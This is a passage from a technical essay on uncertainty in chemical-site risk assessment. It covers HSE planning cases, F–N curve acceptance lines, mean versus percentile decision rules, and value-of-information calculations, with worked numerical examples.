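Neither SOG nor the council had therefore shown that the risk was low enough to move the land out of the inner zone, or even out of the middle zone, where HSE would still advise against so many homes. The decision put the burden of proof on those who wanted to build. To displace HSE's cautious estimate, a critic needed a complete alternative calculation that used the same measure of harm, not just the objection that the estimate was cautious. The Secretary of State also agreed that the societal risk was very high, so societal risk can still influence a planning decision even though HSE's standard method has no threshold for it.

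In another dispute, over flats near gasholders at The Oval in east London, the consultancy Atkins had calculated much lower risks than HSE. HSE replied that Atkins had underestimated both the individual and the societal risk, possibly by more than a factor of five but probably by less than ten. It attributed most of the difference to how far gas escaping from a holder's seal would travel before it became too thin to burn. It argued that Atkins had used an unsuitable model of the gas cloud and had been too optimistic about the effect of a wall around the site. HSE also suspected that Atkins had underestimated how often large accidents happen, because Atkins relied on a list of past accidents that HSE had stopped extending once it had enough for its own purposes.

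This dispute was largely about physics and data, which the parties could examine point by point. But the estimates differed by a factor of five, which is more than the gap between the example plant's median and the limit. An authority that receives two single estimates this far apart has to decide which expert to believe, and it cannot tell from either number alone how confident the expert is.

Developers have also objected to the assumption about quantities. After a planning authority refused permission for 96 homes, the developer argued that the risk assessment should have used the actual quantities of specific chemicals instead of example substances and the maximum permitted amounts. Estates Gazette's *Unicoin Dartford Ltd v Secretary of State for Communities and Local Government* reports that a planning inspector dismissed the appeal and the developer went to court. The developer's approach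 would have described the current risk more accurately, but the site's operator could have made that estimate out of date by using the rest of its permit. If the unused part of the permit is the problem, reducing the permitted quantity would be better than ignoring it, although O'Donnell notes that companies are understandably reluctant to give up this flexibility.

### Whether the caution should be visible

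One argument for the British approach is that the estimates are rough. If the frequency of an accident is uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction, treating 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ as a pass and 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ as a failure assumes more precision than the calculation has. A guide line lets the regulator look more closely at the sites near it and consider what the estimate leaves out. The ALARP duty also makes mistakes less serious, because an operator whose risk is wrongly estimated to be just below the line still has to look for improvements.

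Supporters can also defend using different amounts of caution for different decisions. As HSE points out, refusing permission for new houses costs little compared with making an existing site safer for houses already there. If a mistaken refusal costs little, the regulator can reasonably demand more certainty before allowing people to move in.

The main objection is that cautious inputs have no fixed effect on the result. Suppose the accident frequency at the example plant is the product of three independent quantities: how often gas leaks, how likely it is to ignite, and how likely the wind is to carry it towards the houses. Each has an error factor of about 3.8, and together they give the plant's error factor of 10. For each quantity, the analyst can use either the median or a cautious value at the 84th percentile, which is about 2.2 times the median.

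| Inputs set cautiously | Estimated frequency per year | Percentile of the family | Against the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 50th | below |
| One | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 72nd | below |
| Two | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 88th | above |
| Three | 5.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 96th | above |

An analyst could describe any of the last three rows as a cautious best estimate, yet the plant passes in one and fails in the other two. With one cautious input, the estimate is lower than the family's mean of 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, so a cautious best estimate can still understate the chance of an accident. Two sites with the same published curve may differ greatly in how cautious their estimates are. If analysts are more cautious where data are scarce, some of the 50 or so sites above the criterion may have been there because HSE knew little about them.

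Hidden caution also distorts the ALARP test. Suppose a measure would halve the accident frequency at the example plant for 30 years. With the median frequency, it would prevent 0.0375 deaths, worth about £62,000 at HSE's 2008 value. With a disproportion factor of 10, and ignoring discounting, the operator would have to spend up to about £0.6 million. With one cautious input, the figure rises to £1.4 million. The disproportion factor already favours safety and grows with the estimated risk, so cautious inputs can raise the required spending twice, through the estimate of deaths prevented and through the factor. Society may want operators to spend that much, but the decision would be clearer if all the extra weight given to safety appeared in the factor.

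HSE can reply that analysts should disclose and test their assumptions. Its scientists have long done this. *Health and Safety Executive's risk assessment tool RISKAT* (Nussey, Pantony and Smallwood, 1992) examined how sensitive the agency's estimates were to various uncertainties and to the choice of gas cloud model. Such tests show which cautious assumptions affect the result most. If changing one of them moves the curve across the line, the decision-maker can ask for better evidence about that assumption. But changing one input at a time does not show how likely the true curve is to lie above the line, because that also depends on how probable each alternative is.

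A simple improvement would be to publish a best estimate beside the cautious one. Planners could then see how much of each result was caution, which might be a factor of two at one site and a factor of 20 at another. This would work for leaks and pump failures, where analysts have enough data for a best estimate. HSE's appendix suggests that, for the least understood hazards, analysts have to assume an accident or its consequences because they cannot estimate them, so there would be no best estimate to publish.

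## The case for reading the whole family and dropping the pass-or-fail test

A planner can learn a little about how uncertain the risk is by comparing a best estimate with a cautious one. The whole family of curves would also show how many cross the line, where they cross it and how far they exceed it. The American rule for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant already requires such a display, and some critics of pass-or-fail tests want authorities to base their decisions on the whole family instead of one curve.

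### Counting the curves below the line

The mildest version of this idea is to report the share of the family that lies wholly below the line. The share is 84% at the example plant. It is only 50% for curves X, Y and Z, because a curve must stay below the line at every N to count.

Suppose a curve from the family has a 95% probability of being on or below the acceptance line at 10 deaths and, independently, the same probability at 100 deaths. The family passes a 95th percentile rule at both points, but the probability that a curve is on or below the line at both is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. With ten such independent points, it would be about 60%.

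The points on a real curve are not independent. An accident that kills 100 people also counts at 10 deaths, and an error in a shared failure rate moves the whole curve. The share of curves below the line is 95% if the same curves cross it at both points, and 90% if no curve crosses at both. The analyst cannot tell from the percentile curves alone which case applies, and so has to count the curves that stay below the line.

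Counting does not require many curves. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) illustrates a common sampling method with an imaginary device that has 2,500 possible states, each with its own risk value. The analyst draws 59 states at random and notes the highest value. With 95% probability, at least 95% of the states have a risk no higher than that value. The number 59 comes from the same formula as the 299 curves for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, with 0.95 in place of 0.99. For F–N curves, if 59 randomly drawn curves all lie wholly below the line, the analyst can be 95% confident that at least 95% of the family lies wholly below it too. The example plant would have about a 1 in 30,000 chance of producing such a sample.

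A regulator who requires a minimum share of the curves to stay below the acceptance line is using a pass-or-fail test again and has to choose the minimum. Publishing the share without a minimum avoids that choice but, like a percentile rule, doesn't show how far the other curves rise above the line.

### What a comparison with the line ignores

The share of curves below the line is useful only if the line separates better sites from worse ones. In *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, Evans and Verlander (1997) argue that such lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent conclusions. Their objection applies even when analysts know the curve exactly.

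A curve fails if it lies above the line at a single N, so the verdict depends only on its worst point. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, express this with v, the highest ratio of the curve to the line. RIVM also used v in its study of the new toxicity functions. A site with v = 1 is only just acceptable, however far below the line the rest of its curve lies.

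Høj, in *F-N Criterion lines*, shows how much this can hide. Take the line F = 0.01/N. A site whose only possible accident kills one person may have that accident once in 100 years, which gives 0.01 expected deaths per year. If the accident kills 100 people, it may happen once in 10,000 years, and the expected number is again 0.01. Now take a site whose curve touches the line at every N from 1 to 1,000. The expected number of deaths is the area under the curve, as TU Delft explains, so it equals

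0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.075

All three sites are just acceptable, but the last one kills 7.5 times as many people on average.

The test is said to be inconsistent because its result can change when two systems are combined. Evans and Høj take the line C(n) = 1/n and consider two systems, one with 0.1 accidents per year that kill 10 people and another with 0.01 accidents per year that kill 100. Each has v = 1. If the two together may use the sum of their allowances, the combined line is 2/n. The combined frequency of 10 or more deaths is 0.11, against a limit of 0.2, so v falls to 0.55. Nearly half the combined allowance appears unused, although each system alone was at its limit. If both accidents were 50% more frequent, each system would fail separately with v = 1.5, but together they would pass with v = 0.83.

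A regulator could apply the original line to the combined system instead of adding the allowances. The combined system would then fail with v = 1.1, although both parts pass. Expected deaths do not have this problem, because each system causes one death per year on average and the two together cause two.

Evans and Verlander therefore recommend choosing the option with the lowest expected disutility, the average harm from accidents. This rule has another advantage when the curve is uncertain. The table shows both measures for curves X, Y and Z, assuming that every accident kills either 20 or 200 people.

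| Curve | Weight | Worst ratio to the line, v | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 0.10 | 0.0014 |
| Y | 30% | 1.20 | 0.0128 |
| Z | 20% | 1.20 | 0.0138 |
| Weighted average of the three results | | 0.65 | 0.0073 |
| Result for the mean curve | | 0.42 | 0.0073 |

The worst ratio depends on whether the analyst averages the curves before or after comparing them with the line, but the expected number of deaths does not.

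The usual defence of lines is practical. The consultancy TÜV Rheinland's *Societal risk criteria* concedes that they have drawbacks but considers them helpful in context, because the graph clearly shows how accident size and frequency are related. It adds that a steep line favours designs with less potential for very large accidents. An expected number of deaths shows neither of these things, which is why Kaplan and Garrick wanted to keep the curve. The error a line introduces can also be small compared with the uncertainty in the frequencies. On a line with a = 1 that ends at 1,000 deaths, the expected deaths at two just-acceptable sites can differ by a factor of at most 7.5, while the example plant's frequency is uncertain by a factor of 100 between its 5th and 95th percentiles. Where the ALARP duty applies, a site below the line still has to look for improvements.

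Høj is especially critical of steep lines. He shows that when an analyst converts accidents into money, the slope works like an exponent on the number of deaths. If preventing one death is worth 7 million Swiss francs, a slope of 2 implies a value of 700 million for each death in an accident that kills 100 people. The harm attributed to that accident beyond the deaths themselves is about 69 billion francs. For an accident that kills 1,000, it is nearly 7 trillion with a slope of 2 and about 7,000 trillion with a slope of 3, which is many times the world's annual economic output. Høj recommends estimating the indirect effects of large accidents directly instead of expressing them through the slope.

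Matching the measure of harm to the line's slope does not solve the worst-point problem either. On the line 0.01/N², with harm proportional to the square of the number of deaths, every just-acceptable site with one type of accident scores 0.01, but a site that touches the line at every N up to 1,000 scores 0.13.

### Ranking options when the curves are uncertain

Evans and Verlander's rule uses the average harm, so the spread of the family affects it only through the mean. Bedford (2013), in *Decision Making for Group Risk Reduction*, wanted a way to rank F–N curves that also accounts for epistemic uncertainty. Authorities need such a ranking to compare ways of reducing a risk, because the curves of two options often cross and each option has its own family of curves.

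Since the mid-1970s, analysts have summarised F–N curves with a disutility function that has one adjustable parameter, and have described a higher value of this parameter as greater "risk aversion". Bedford shows that the function is averse to disasters but risk neutral. It gives extra weight to large accidents and is insensitive to uncertainty about how often accidents happen.

If the harm of an accident with n deaths is nᵃ, the expected harm per year is the sum of each accident's frequency times nᵃ. This sum is linear in the frequencies, so averaging it over the family replaces each frequency with its mean. A plant with a known frequency of 1.33 × 10⁻⁴ therefore gets the same score as the example plant, whatever the value of a.

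Bedford's alternative has two parameters, one for aversion to disasters and one for aversion to risk, and it does respond to epistemic uncertainty. He suggests using it to compare design changes or to value risk reductions in a cost-benefit analysis. A simple formula with the same two features is

score = Σ pₖ (Σ fₖᵢ nᵢᵃ)ᵇ

where pₖ is the weight of curve k and fₖᵢ is the frequency that this curve gives to an accident with nᵢ deaths. With b = 1, only the means matter. With b above 1, curves with high frequencies count more than in proportion to their weight.

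Suppose the example plant's operator can either halve the accident frequency, leaving the error factor at 10, or switch to a well-understood design with a known frequency of 8 × 10⁻⁵. Every accident kills 50 people, so the value of *a* does not affect the ranking. The last column gives the known frequency that would score the same as each option.

| Option | Mean frequency per year | Equivalent known frequency with b = 2 |
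|---|---|---|
| Leave the plant as it is | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Halve the frequency | 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Switch to the well-understood design | 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

Halving the frequency is better with b = 1, and the well-understood design is better with b = 2. But an accident next year is 20% more likely with that design, so people living near the plant would face more risk because the regulator dislikes uncertainty. This is hard to justify for a single plant, but easier if a regulator licenses 1,000 plants that share the same modelling error. The country might then have 5 accidents in a century or 50, and it could reasonably accept a slightly higher average to make 50 less likely.

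The value of the disaster parameter is also open to dispute. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* defines catastrophe aversion as a preference for a narrower spread of losses with the same average. Its review of research from psychology, behavioural economics and the decision sciences finds more evidence against such a preference than for it. HSE's literature review came to a similar conclusion about accidents. A regulator therefore cannot simply assume that the public is averse to disasters, though it may still decide that society ought to be.

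### Showing how strong the knowledge is

Two analysts may both estimate that an accident happens once in 7,500 years, one from decades of records and the other from a crude model and a guess. Terje Aven of the University of Stavanger and other risk researchers argue that decision-makers should see this difference in evidence. Goerlandt and Reniers (2016), in *On the assessment of uncertainty in risk diagrams*, agree and doubt that a family of curves shows the difference.

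Critics of the family of curves point out that the "true" frequency each curve refers to is hard to interpret, since nobody can run the same plant a great many times. Many researchers also consider a probability of a probability meaningless. The critics' most practical objection is that analysts vary only some of a model's inputs, so the family covers part of the uncertainty but seems to cover all of it. It also doesn't show whether the assumptions are poor or the data unreliable.

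The alternative is to state one probability and rate the evidence behind it. In a scheme that Flage and Aven proposed in 2009, uncertainty is low if the assumptions are very reasonable, reliable data are plentiful, experts agree and the models predict well. It is high if one or more of these conditions clearly fail, and medium in between. Goerlandt and Reniers found the scheme ambiguous because a rater could defend either "medium" or "high" when one kind of evidence is poor and the other three are good. A later version reserves "high" for cases where all four kinds of evidence are poor. That removes the ambiguity, but 14 of the 16 possible combinations are then rated "medium".

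They propose rating each kind of evidence separately with a traffic-light colour, and using grey for any kind the analysis did not need.

| Evidence | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|
| Data | plentiful, accurate, from a reliable source | scarce, with many errors |
| Models | many tests that agree with the model | few tests, or large discrepancies |
| Expert judgement | more than 75% of peers support it | less than 25% support it |
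| Assumptions | most peers would make them, and they have little influence on the result | few peers would make them, and they largely determine the result |

They suggest two diagrams, both with probability on one axis and consequences on the other. One shows the spread of possible outcomes as a box plot, with the coloured lights beside it. The other marks each event with a bubble divided into coloured segments, adds uncertainty intervals, and puts a star in the middle. The most dangerous assumption determines the star's colour, which shows how far the results could deviate if the main assumptions were wrong. Both diagrams can show separate ratings of the evidence for the probability and for the consequences. This would help with shipping accidents, for example, where good simulation models exist for the consequences but the probability is very uncertain.

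These displays cover doubts that a family of curves omits. At the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a red light for the assumption about plutonium chemistry would have shown readers a doubt that 300 closely spaced curves could not. But a colour cannot replace the spread of the curves, because it does not show whether the chance of exceeding the limit is 2% or 40%. Agreement among peers is also weak evidence when they all learned the same method. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) ranks a family of curves highest among six levels of uncertainty treatment, above a single curve, because the distance between the curves indicates how much confidence the mean deserves. It makes sense to use the family for the uncertainties that analysts can quantify and the ratings for the rest.

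Even the whole family of curves leaves out hazards that nobody has imagined. In *Adapting scenario planning to create an expectation for surprises* (2025), Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, including Aven, want risk assessments to go beyond probability and prepare their users for surprises. They adapt a method from scenario planning to do this.

Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, started from about 370 publications and concluded that graphical and qualitative methods help people interpret uncertainty. But they also found that in many fields, few organisations yet use methods for representing uncertainty in their routine risk management, which they attribute partly to a lack of guidance on which method to choose.

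### Why regulators want a yes or a no

Goerlandt and Reniers want the decision-maker, not the analyst, to judge the overall strength of the evidence, because people differ in whether they trust data and models more than expert judgement. This is a problem for a regulator because two officials could reach opposite decisions from the same diagram, and a company refused a permit could fairly ask what it should have done differently.

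A regulator has to answer a permit application with a yes or a no, and the people affected want to know the standard in advance. After the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, the inspector recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. HSE did so in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*.

Regulators can also object that open weighing invites bargaining. Frantzich (1998), in *Uncertainty and Risk Analysis in Fire Safety Engineering*, describes fire safety design in Sweden after the government replaced detailed rules with general objectives. To show that people could escape from a building in time, the architect had to assume values such as how quickly they would react to a fire. No agreed values existed, so the architect picked from a range of credible ones or settled them in a group with the contractor, the authorities and other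 specialists. Whether such a group met probably depended on the building's owner, and the local authority had largely withdrawn from the design process.

Frantzich developed a method that presents F–N curves as statistical distributions and applied it to a hospital ward. But he considered it too complex for everyday design, where he preferred simple rules with fixed input values. Experts would use the full uncertainty analysis to derive those values from a stated level of risk.

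The Dutch duty to give reasons largely failed to make authorities weigh societal risk, which also supports the regulators' case for keeping a line. These are good reasons to keep one, but a regulator can do so and still consider the whole family of curves. A fixed rule can decide the clear cases, where almost every curve lies on the same side. When the family straddles the line, the regulator can also grant a temporary permit, attach conditions or ask for more evidence before making a final decision.

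### When more study is worth its cost

The family of curves can show whether asking for more evidence is worthwhile. The method, value-of-information analysis, compares the best decision on present knowledge with the decisions that would follow from each possible result of a study. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) gives a typical measure of how good a decision is:

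utility = −(probability of failure × cost of a failure) − cost of the action

The probability of failure depends on both the action and the quantities that the analyst does not know.

Suppose the operator of the example plant could replace its dangerous substance with a harmless one for £495,000, which would prevent the accident for the remaining 30 years of the plant's life. At HSE's 2008 value of £1.65 million per death, an accident that kills 50 people costs £82.5 million. Without discounting, the replacement is worth its price if the accident frequency exceeds

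495,000 / (30 × 82,500,000) = 2 × 10⁻⁴ per year

At this price, the break-even frequency equals the limit. The mean frequency of 1.33 × 10⁻⁴ gives an expected loss of about £330,000, which is less than the price, so on present knowledge the plant should stay as it is.

A study might show that this is a mistake. There is a 16% chance that the true frequency exceeds the limit. If it does, the frequency averages about 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ and the expected loss is £1.35 million, so replacing the substance would save about £850,000 after the cost of replacement. A study that revealed the exact frequency would be worth 16% of £850,000, or about £140,000.

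No study will determine the exact frequency, but one might remove part of the uncertainty. If the leak rate, the ignition probability and the wind contribute equally to that uncertainty, a study that established only the ignition probability would have about an 18% chance of raising the mean frequency above the limit. The study would be worth about £60,000, so the regulator should ask for it if it costs £40,000 but not if it costs £100,000.

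If the engineers knew that the frequency was 1.33 × 10⁻⁴, a study would be worth nothing, because no result could change the decision. The two plants have identical mean curves, so a regulator who sees only the mean cannot tell which plant to study. A study also would not help at a plant whose whole family of curves lies far above or far below the break-even point.

However, the calculation undervalues investigation when the analyst is overconfident. An analyst who gives the example plant an error factor of 4 instead of 10 would value perfect information at only about £13,000, and would probably conclude that nobody needs to investigate. The strength-of-knowledge ratings can help the regulator notice this problem, because a red light for the data or the models is a sign that the family may be too narrow.

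The regulator may also have to require the study, since an operator whose plant already passes on the mean has nothing to gain from it. The regulator could grant a two-year permit on condition that the operator investigates the chance of ignition in that time. The chance of an accident during those two years is about 1 in 3,750.

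## How the verdicts change as the uncertainty grows

An operator that investigates its plant usually narrows the family of curves. Whether this helps it get a licence depends on the decision rule, because the mean and the percentiles respond differently to the width of the family. The 95th percentile is a stricter test than the mean at the example plant, but it can be more lenient at a plant that analysts understand very poorly.

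### How fast the mean and the 95th percentile grow

A lognormal frequency f can be written as

f = m × exp(σz)

where m is the median and z is a random number from the standard bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The larger σ is, the wider the family. Since z has a 95% chance of being below 1.645, the 95th percentile of f is m × exp(1.645σ). Dividing by the median gives the error factor, so

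σ = ln(error factor) / 1.645

The mean is m times the average of exp(σz). The height of the bell curve at z is proportional to exp(−z²/2), so each value of z contributes to the average in proportion to

exp(σz) × exp(−z²/2) = exp(σ²/2) × exp(−(z − σ)²/2)

The last factor is the same bell curve moved to the right by σ. Moving a curve does not change its area, so the average is exp(σ²/2), and

mean = m × exp(σ²/2)

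The moved curve also shows that half of the mean comes from values of z above σ. At the example plant, where σ is 1.40, these are the highest 8% of the family.

The table keeps the plant's median at 5 × 10⁻⁵ per year and varies the error factor. The limit is 2 × 10⁻⁴.

| Error factor | σ | Mean | 95th percentile | Chance that the true frequency exceeds the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 6 × 10⁻⁵, passes | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, passes | 2% |
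| 10 | 1.40 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, passes | 5 × 10⁻⁴, fails | 16% |
| 30 | 2.07 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁴, fails | 1.5 × 10⁻³, fails | 25% |
| 300 | 3.47 | 2 × 10⁻², fails | 1.5 × 10⁻², fails | 34% |

A regulator that used the median would license the plant in every row, even the last, where the mean is 400 times the median. The limit is four times the median, so the plant fails on the 95th percentile once the error factor exceeds 4. It fails on the mean once the error factor exceeds about 15. The 95th-percentile and mean rules disagree about this plant only when the error factor is between 4 and about 15.

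Error factors in that range are common. NRC's *Perspectives and Uses*, part of a study of five American reactors, gives core damage frequency ranges that span one to two powers of ten between the 5th and 95th percentiles, which corresponds to error factors of about 3 to 10. The NRC also observes that uncertainties tend to be larger relative to the estimate when the frequency is lower. At the Grand Gulf plant, the median was around one in a million per year, but the 95th percentile was more than ten times higher. A very safe plant can therefore have a wide family of curves, and its mean may be much higher than its median.

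### When the percentile becomes the more lenient test

On the logarithmic scale, the mean lies σ²/2 above the median, which is σ/2 standard deviations. At the example plant this is 0.7 standard deviations, which puts the mean at about the 76th percentile, but the mean moves to higher percentiles as σ grows. It exceeds the 84th percentile, which is one standard deviation above the median, when σ is greater than 2 (an error factor of about 27), and the 95th when σ is greater than 3.29 (an error factor of about 224).

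Beyond these points, a plant can pass the percentile test but fail the mean test. For example, a plant with a median of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and an error factor of 300 has a 95th percentile of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, below the limit, but a mean of 2.04 × 10⁻⁴, just above it.

An error factor of 224 can arise when a risk is the product of several poorly known quantities. In *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?*, a 1989 article on cancer risks from pollution, Finkel considers a risk with three such components, each uncertain by a "factor of 100", by which he means that two standard deviations correspond to a factor of 100. The combined error factor is about 700, and the mean is about four times the 95th percentile. Finkel concludes that the 95th percentile would be cautious in terms of probability but not in terms of the actual consequences.

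Overconfident experts can also understate the spread. Britton and colleagues warn that experts asked for the 5th and 95th percentiles tend to give values closer to the 25th and 75th. If an expert's stated error factor of 10 actually described the 75th percentile, the true error factor would be about 275.

Earthquake analysts have seen the reversal at lower percentiles. *Seismic Working Group Meeting of March 11, 1991*, from a US Department of Energy standard, compares two sets of hazard curves, from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute. Livermore's mean curve generally lay above the 85th percentile at the sites it evaluated. If the uncertainty is lognormal, that implies an error factor of at least 30. At those sites, the mean would generally have been a stricter choice than the 84th percentile, which engineers have proposed for designing nuclear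 structures.

The working group doubted that the curves above the 85th percentile were realistic. It did not adopt the stricter figure, and it decided that neither study's mean should serve as the single curve for risk assessments. *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* argues instead that the mean is always preferable if decision-makers need one curve.

According to *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments* (Aldama-Bustos and Douglas, 2026), Cornell found in 1992 that the two studies had broadly similar medians, but that Livermore's wider spread produced much higher means. As a possible compromise, he proposed multiplying a study's median by a mean-to-median ratio taken from studies with better-constrained uncertainty. This prevents one team's very wide spread from deciding the result, but it would understate the risk at a site that really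 is less well understood than the others.

### How the rules affect the incentive to learn

If better knowledge leaves the median unchanged, it lowers both the mean and the 95th percentile, so the operator benefits under either rule. The result is different if the mean stays the same. The ratio of the 95th percentile to the mean is

exp(1.645σ − σ²/2)

which is highest at σ = 1.645, an error factor of about 15. Up to that point, more uncertainty raises the 95th percentile. Beyond it, the median falls so quickly that the 95th percentile falls too. The next table keeps the mean at the example plant's 1.33 × 10⁻⁴, which always passes.

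| Error factor | Median | 95th percentile | Chance that the true frequency exceeds the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴, fails | 17% |
| 10 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴, fails | 16% |
| 15 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.2 × 10⁻⁴, fails | 14% |
| 100 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴, fails | 6% |
| 300 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.8 × 10⁻⁵, passes | 3% |

The expected number of accidents is the same in every row. In the last row, where the analysts know least, the plant passes because the danger is concentrated in a few very high frequencies with a combined weight of less than 5%.

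Analysts sometimes decide by convention whether to treat a reported failure rate as a mean or a median. Britton and colleagues explain that a contractor may report a component's failure rate as a single number, such as 50 failures per million hours, and leave the risk analyst to attach an error factor. Aerospace analysts usually treat the number as the mean. Raising the error factor from 3 to 9 then raises the 95th percentile from 120 to 184, but raising it to 100 lowers the percentile to 99. If they treat the number as the median, the same increase from 3 to 9 raises the 95th percentile from 150 to 450, and larger error factors raise it further. Britton and colleagues recommend the median for this purpose. In their example, the choice between a proven design and a redundant one depended on which convention the analyst used.

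The reversal also changes whether an operator wants a study. At the example plant, only the 95th percentile rule gives the operator a reason to commission one. At the plant with a median of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and an error factor of 300, only the mean rule does. Suppose a study would reduce this plant's error factor to 30, but nobody can predict its result. Under the mean rule, the plant narrowly fails now and would have about a 92% chance of passing after the study. Under the 95th percentile rule, it already passes and would have about an 18% chance of failing afterwards, so the operator would have good reason not to commission the study.

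Other cautious rules can have a similar effect. Finkel gives the example of an agency that announces it will use only the animal test that gives the highest estimate of a chemical's potency. A company then has almost no incentive to pay for another test, because the result could only make its position worse.

Some confidence requirements treat lack of knowledge the same as chance variation. Hadjian (2004), in *Earthquake Reliability of Structures*, examines nuclear engineers' measure of a structure's strength, the shaking at which they are 95% confident that the probability of failure is no more than 5%. It depends on the sum of two standard deviations, one for chance variation and one for lack of knowledge. The result is therefore the same whether these are 0.55 and 0.24 or 0.24 and 0.55, although the engineers know much less in the second case.

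### How much depends on the lognormal shape

Analysts often calculate a risk by multiplying many uncertain factors, so its distribution should be close to lognormal. The logarithm of the product is a sum, and sums of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve. Hadjian makes this argument for earthquake hazard. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas found that the percentiles generally followed a lognormal distribution in 30 assessments for critical infrastructure, nearly all of it nuclear.

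This evidence is about the strength of shaking at a given frequency, not the frequency of accidents. The percentiles in those assessments mostly lie between the 5th and the 95th, so they support the lognormal shape in the middle of the family but hardly test the extreme end, which affects the mean most. The lognormal distributions Hadjian fitted to one set of hazard curves reproduced most of the medians closely but understated the means by 9% to 16%.

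The lognormal distribution also becomes implausible at the extreme end. If the example plant had an error factor of 300, half of its mean would come from frequencies above eight accidents per year, each killing 50 people. The mean would also no longer approximate the chance of an accident next year, because that chance cannot exceed 100% however high the frequency. That chance would be about 0.7%, a third of the mean.

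If the plant has run for 50 years without the accident, the analysts might reasonably cut off the distribution at a frequency of once in ten years, because any higher frequency would give less than a 0.7% chance of such a record. The mean then falls from 2 × 10⁻² to about 2 × 10⁻³, while the 95th percentile falls from 1.5 × 10⁻² to 1 × 10⁻². The plant still fails both tests, but the percentile is again the stricter one. With an error factor of 10, the same cut-off changes almost nothing. The verdicts in the first table are therefore fairly robust, but the reversal at the 95th percentile depends on frequencies that operating experience may already have ruled out.

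A slightly different shape can also push the mean the other way. Schmoyer, Beauchamp and colleagues, in *Difficulties with the lognormal model in mean estimation and testing*, point out that a variable has an infinite mean if its logarithm follows a t-distribution, which resembles the bell curve but has heavier tails. Any plant whose uncertainty was described by such a distribution would fail the mean rule, whatever its median. For pollutant concentrations, Schmoyer and colleagues suggest distributions with thinner upper tails, such as the gamma distribution.

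Whatever the shape of the distribution, the 95th percentile can never be more than 20 times the mean, because at least 5% of the family lies at or above the 95th percentile and so contributes at least 5% of that value to the mean. If a plant passes the mean rule, its 95th percentile is therefore at most 20 times the limit. But passing the percentile rule does not limit the mean, since the highest 5% of frequencies can be arbitrarily high. A regulator that prefers a percentile can close this gap by also requiring the mean to be below the limit.

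### One plant or many

A percentile rule does not determine how many accidents a regulator responsible for many plants should expect. Suppose 1,000 plants each have a 95th percentile exactly at the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴, and their frequencies are independently uncertain. The regulator should expect about 5 accidents in a century if the error factor is 10 and about 27 if it is 300, although every plant passes the same test in both cases.

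Even 1,000 plants may be too few for the second prediction to come true. Half of the 27 expected accidents come from the roughly one plant in 3,800 with an accident frequency above once in nine years. There is a 77% chance that none of the 1,000 plants is that dangerous, and the expected number is then about 14. If there is such a plant, the regulator would probably discover it after the first accident and could close it, which would also reduce the total. With an error factor of 10, half of the expected accidents come from about 80 of the plants, so the actual number is much more likely to be close to the prediction.

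A regulator that uses a percentile to decide which plants to improve first can put them in the wrong order. Suppose it must choose between the plant with a mean of 2.04 × 10⁻⁴ and a 95th percentile of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, and one with an error factor of 15, a mean of 7.8 × 10⁻⁵ and a 95th percentile of 3 × 10⁻⁴. The second plant's 95th percentile is twice as high, but if the regulator can make only one of them safe, it would prevent more deaths on average by choosing the first, which has the higher mean. *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* similarly concludes that relying on high estimates protects health under some reasonable assumptions but not under others.

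Having only one plant to judge is not in itself a reason to prefer a percentile to the mean. The plant either has the accident or does not, so we cannot observe the mean as an average over many plants, but a resident's chance of dying next year does not depend on how many other plants the regulator has licensed.

If 1,000 plants all share the same modelling error, that error does not average out across them. With an error factor of 300, the mean number of accidents in a century would still be 27, but there would probably be none.

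## How far apart experts' curves lie and what the lines were set against

The error factor largely determines which rules the example plant passes, and the analysts choose it themselves. A regulator can check whether they are overconfident by giving the same plant to several teams and comparing their answers, as European researchers have done with chemical sites. A regulator also needs to know whether the people who set the acceptance line had cautious or realistic estimates in mind, because the same limit is stricter for cautious ones.

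### Seven teams and one ammonia store

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre organised its first exercise on chemical sites in the late 1980s. It asked expert teams to analyse an ammonia store with undersea and underground pipelines, to compare their methods and assess the uncertainty. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, lists a joint team from the Belgian company Vinçotte and the chemical company Solvay. Another CORDIS entry describes a plan to run the risk program SAFETI twice, once quickly with default settings and once in detail, while the Dutch environment ministry repeated the quick run independently. This would let the researchers separate differences between teams from differences between methods. The exercise did not cover F–N curves.

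*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes a later project, ASSURANCE, in which seven teams from six countries analysed another ammonia store. The teams included HSE and the Dutch research organisation TNO. The plant had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten pressurised tanks for 100 tonnes each, a ship terminal, a pipeline and a station for road tankers. All the teams received the same documents and could visit the site. The organisers invented the surroundings and put far more people near the plant than European countries would allow, so that differences between the results would be easier to see.

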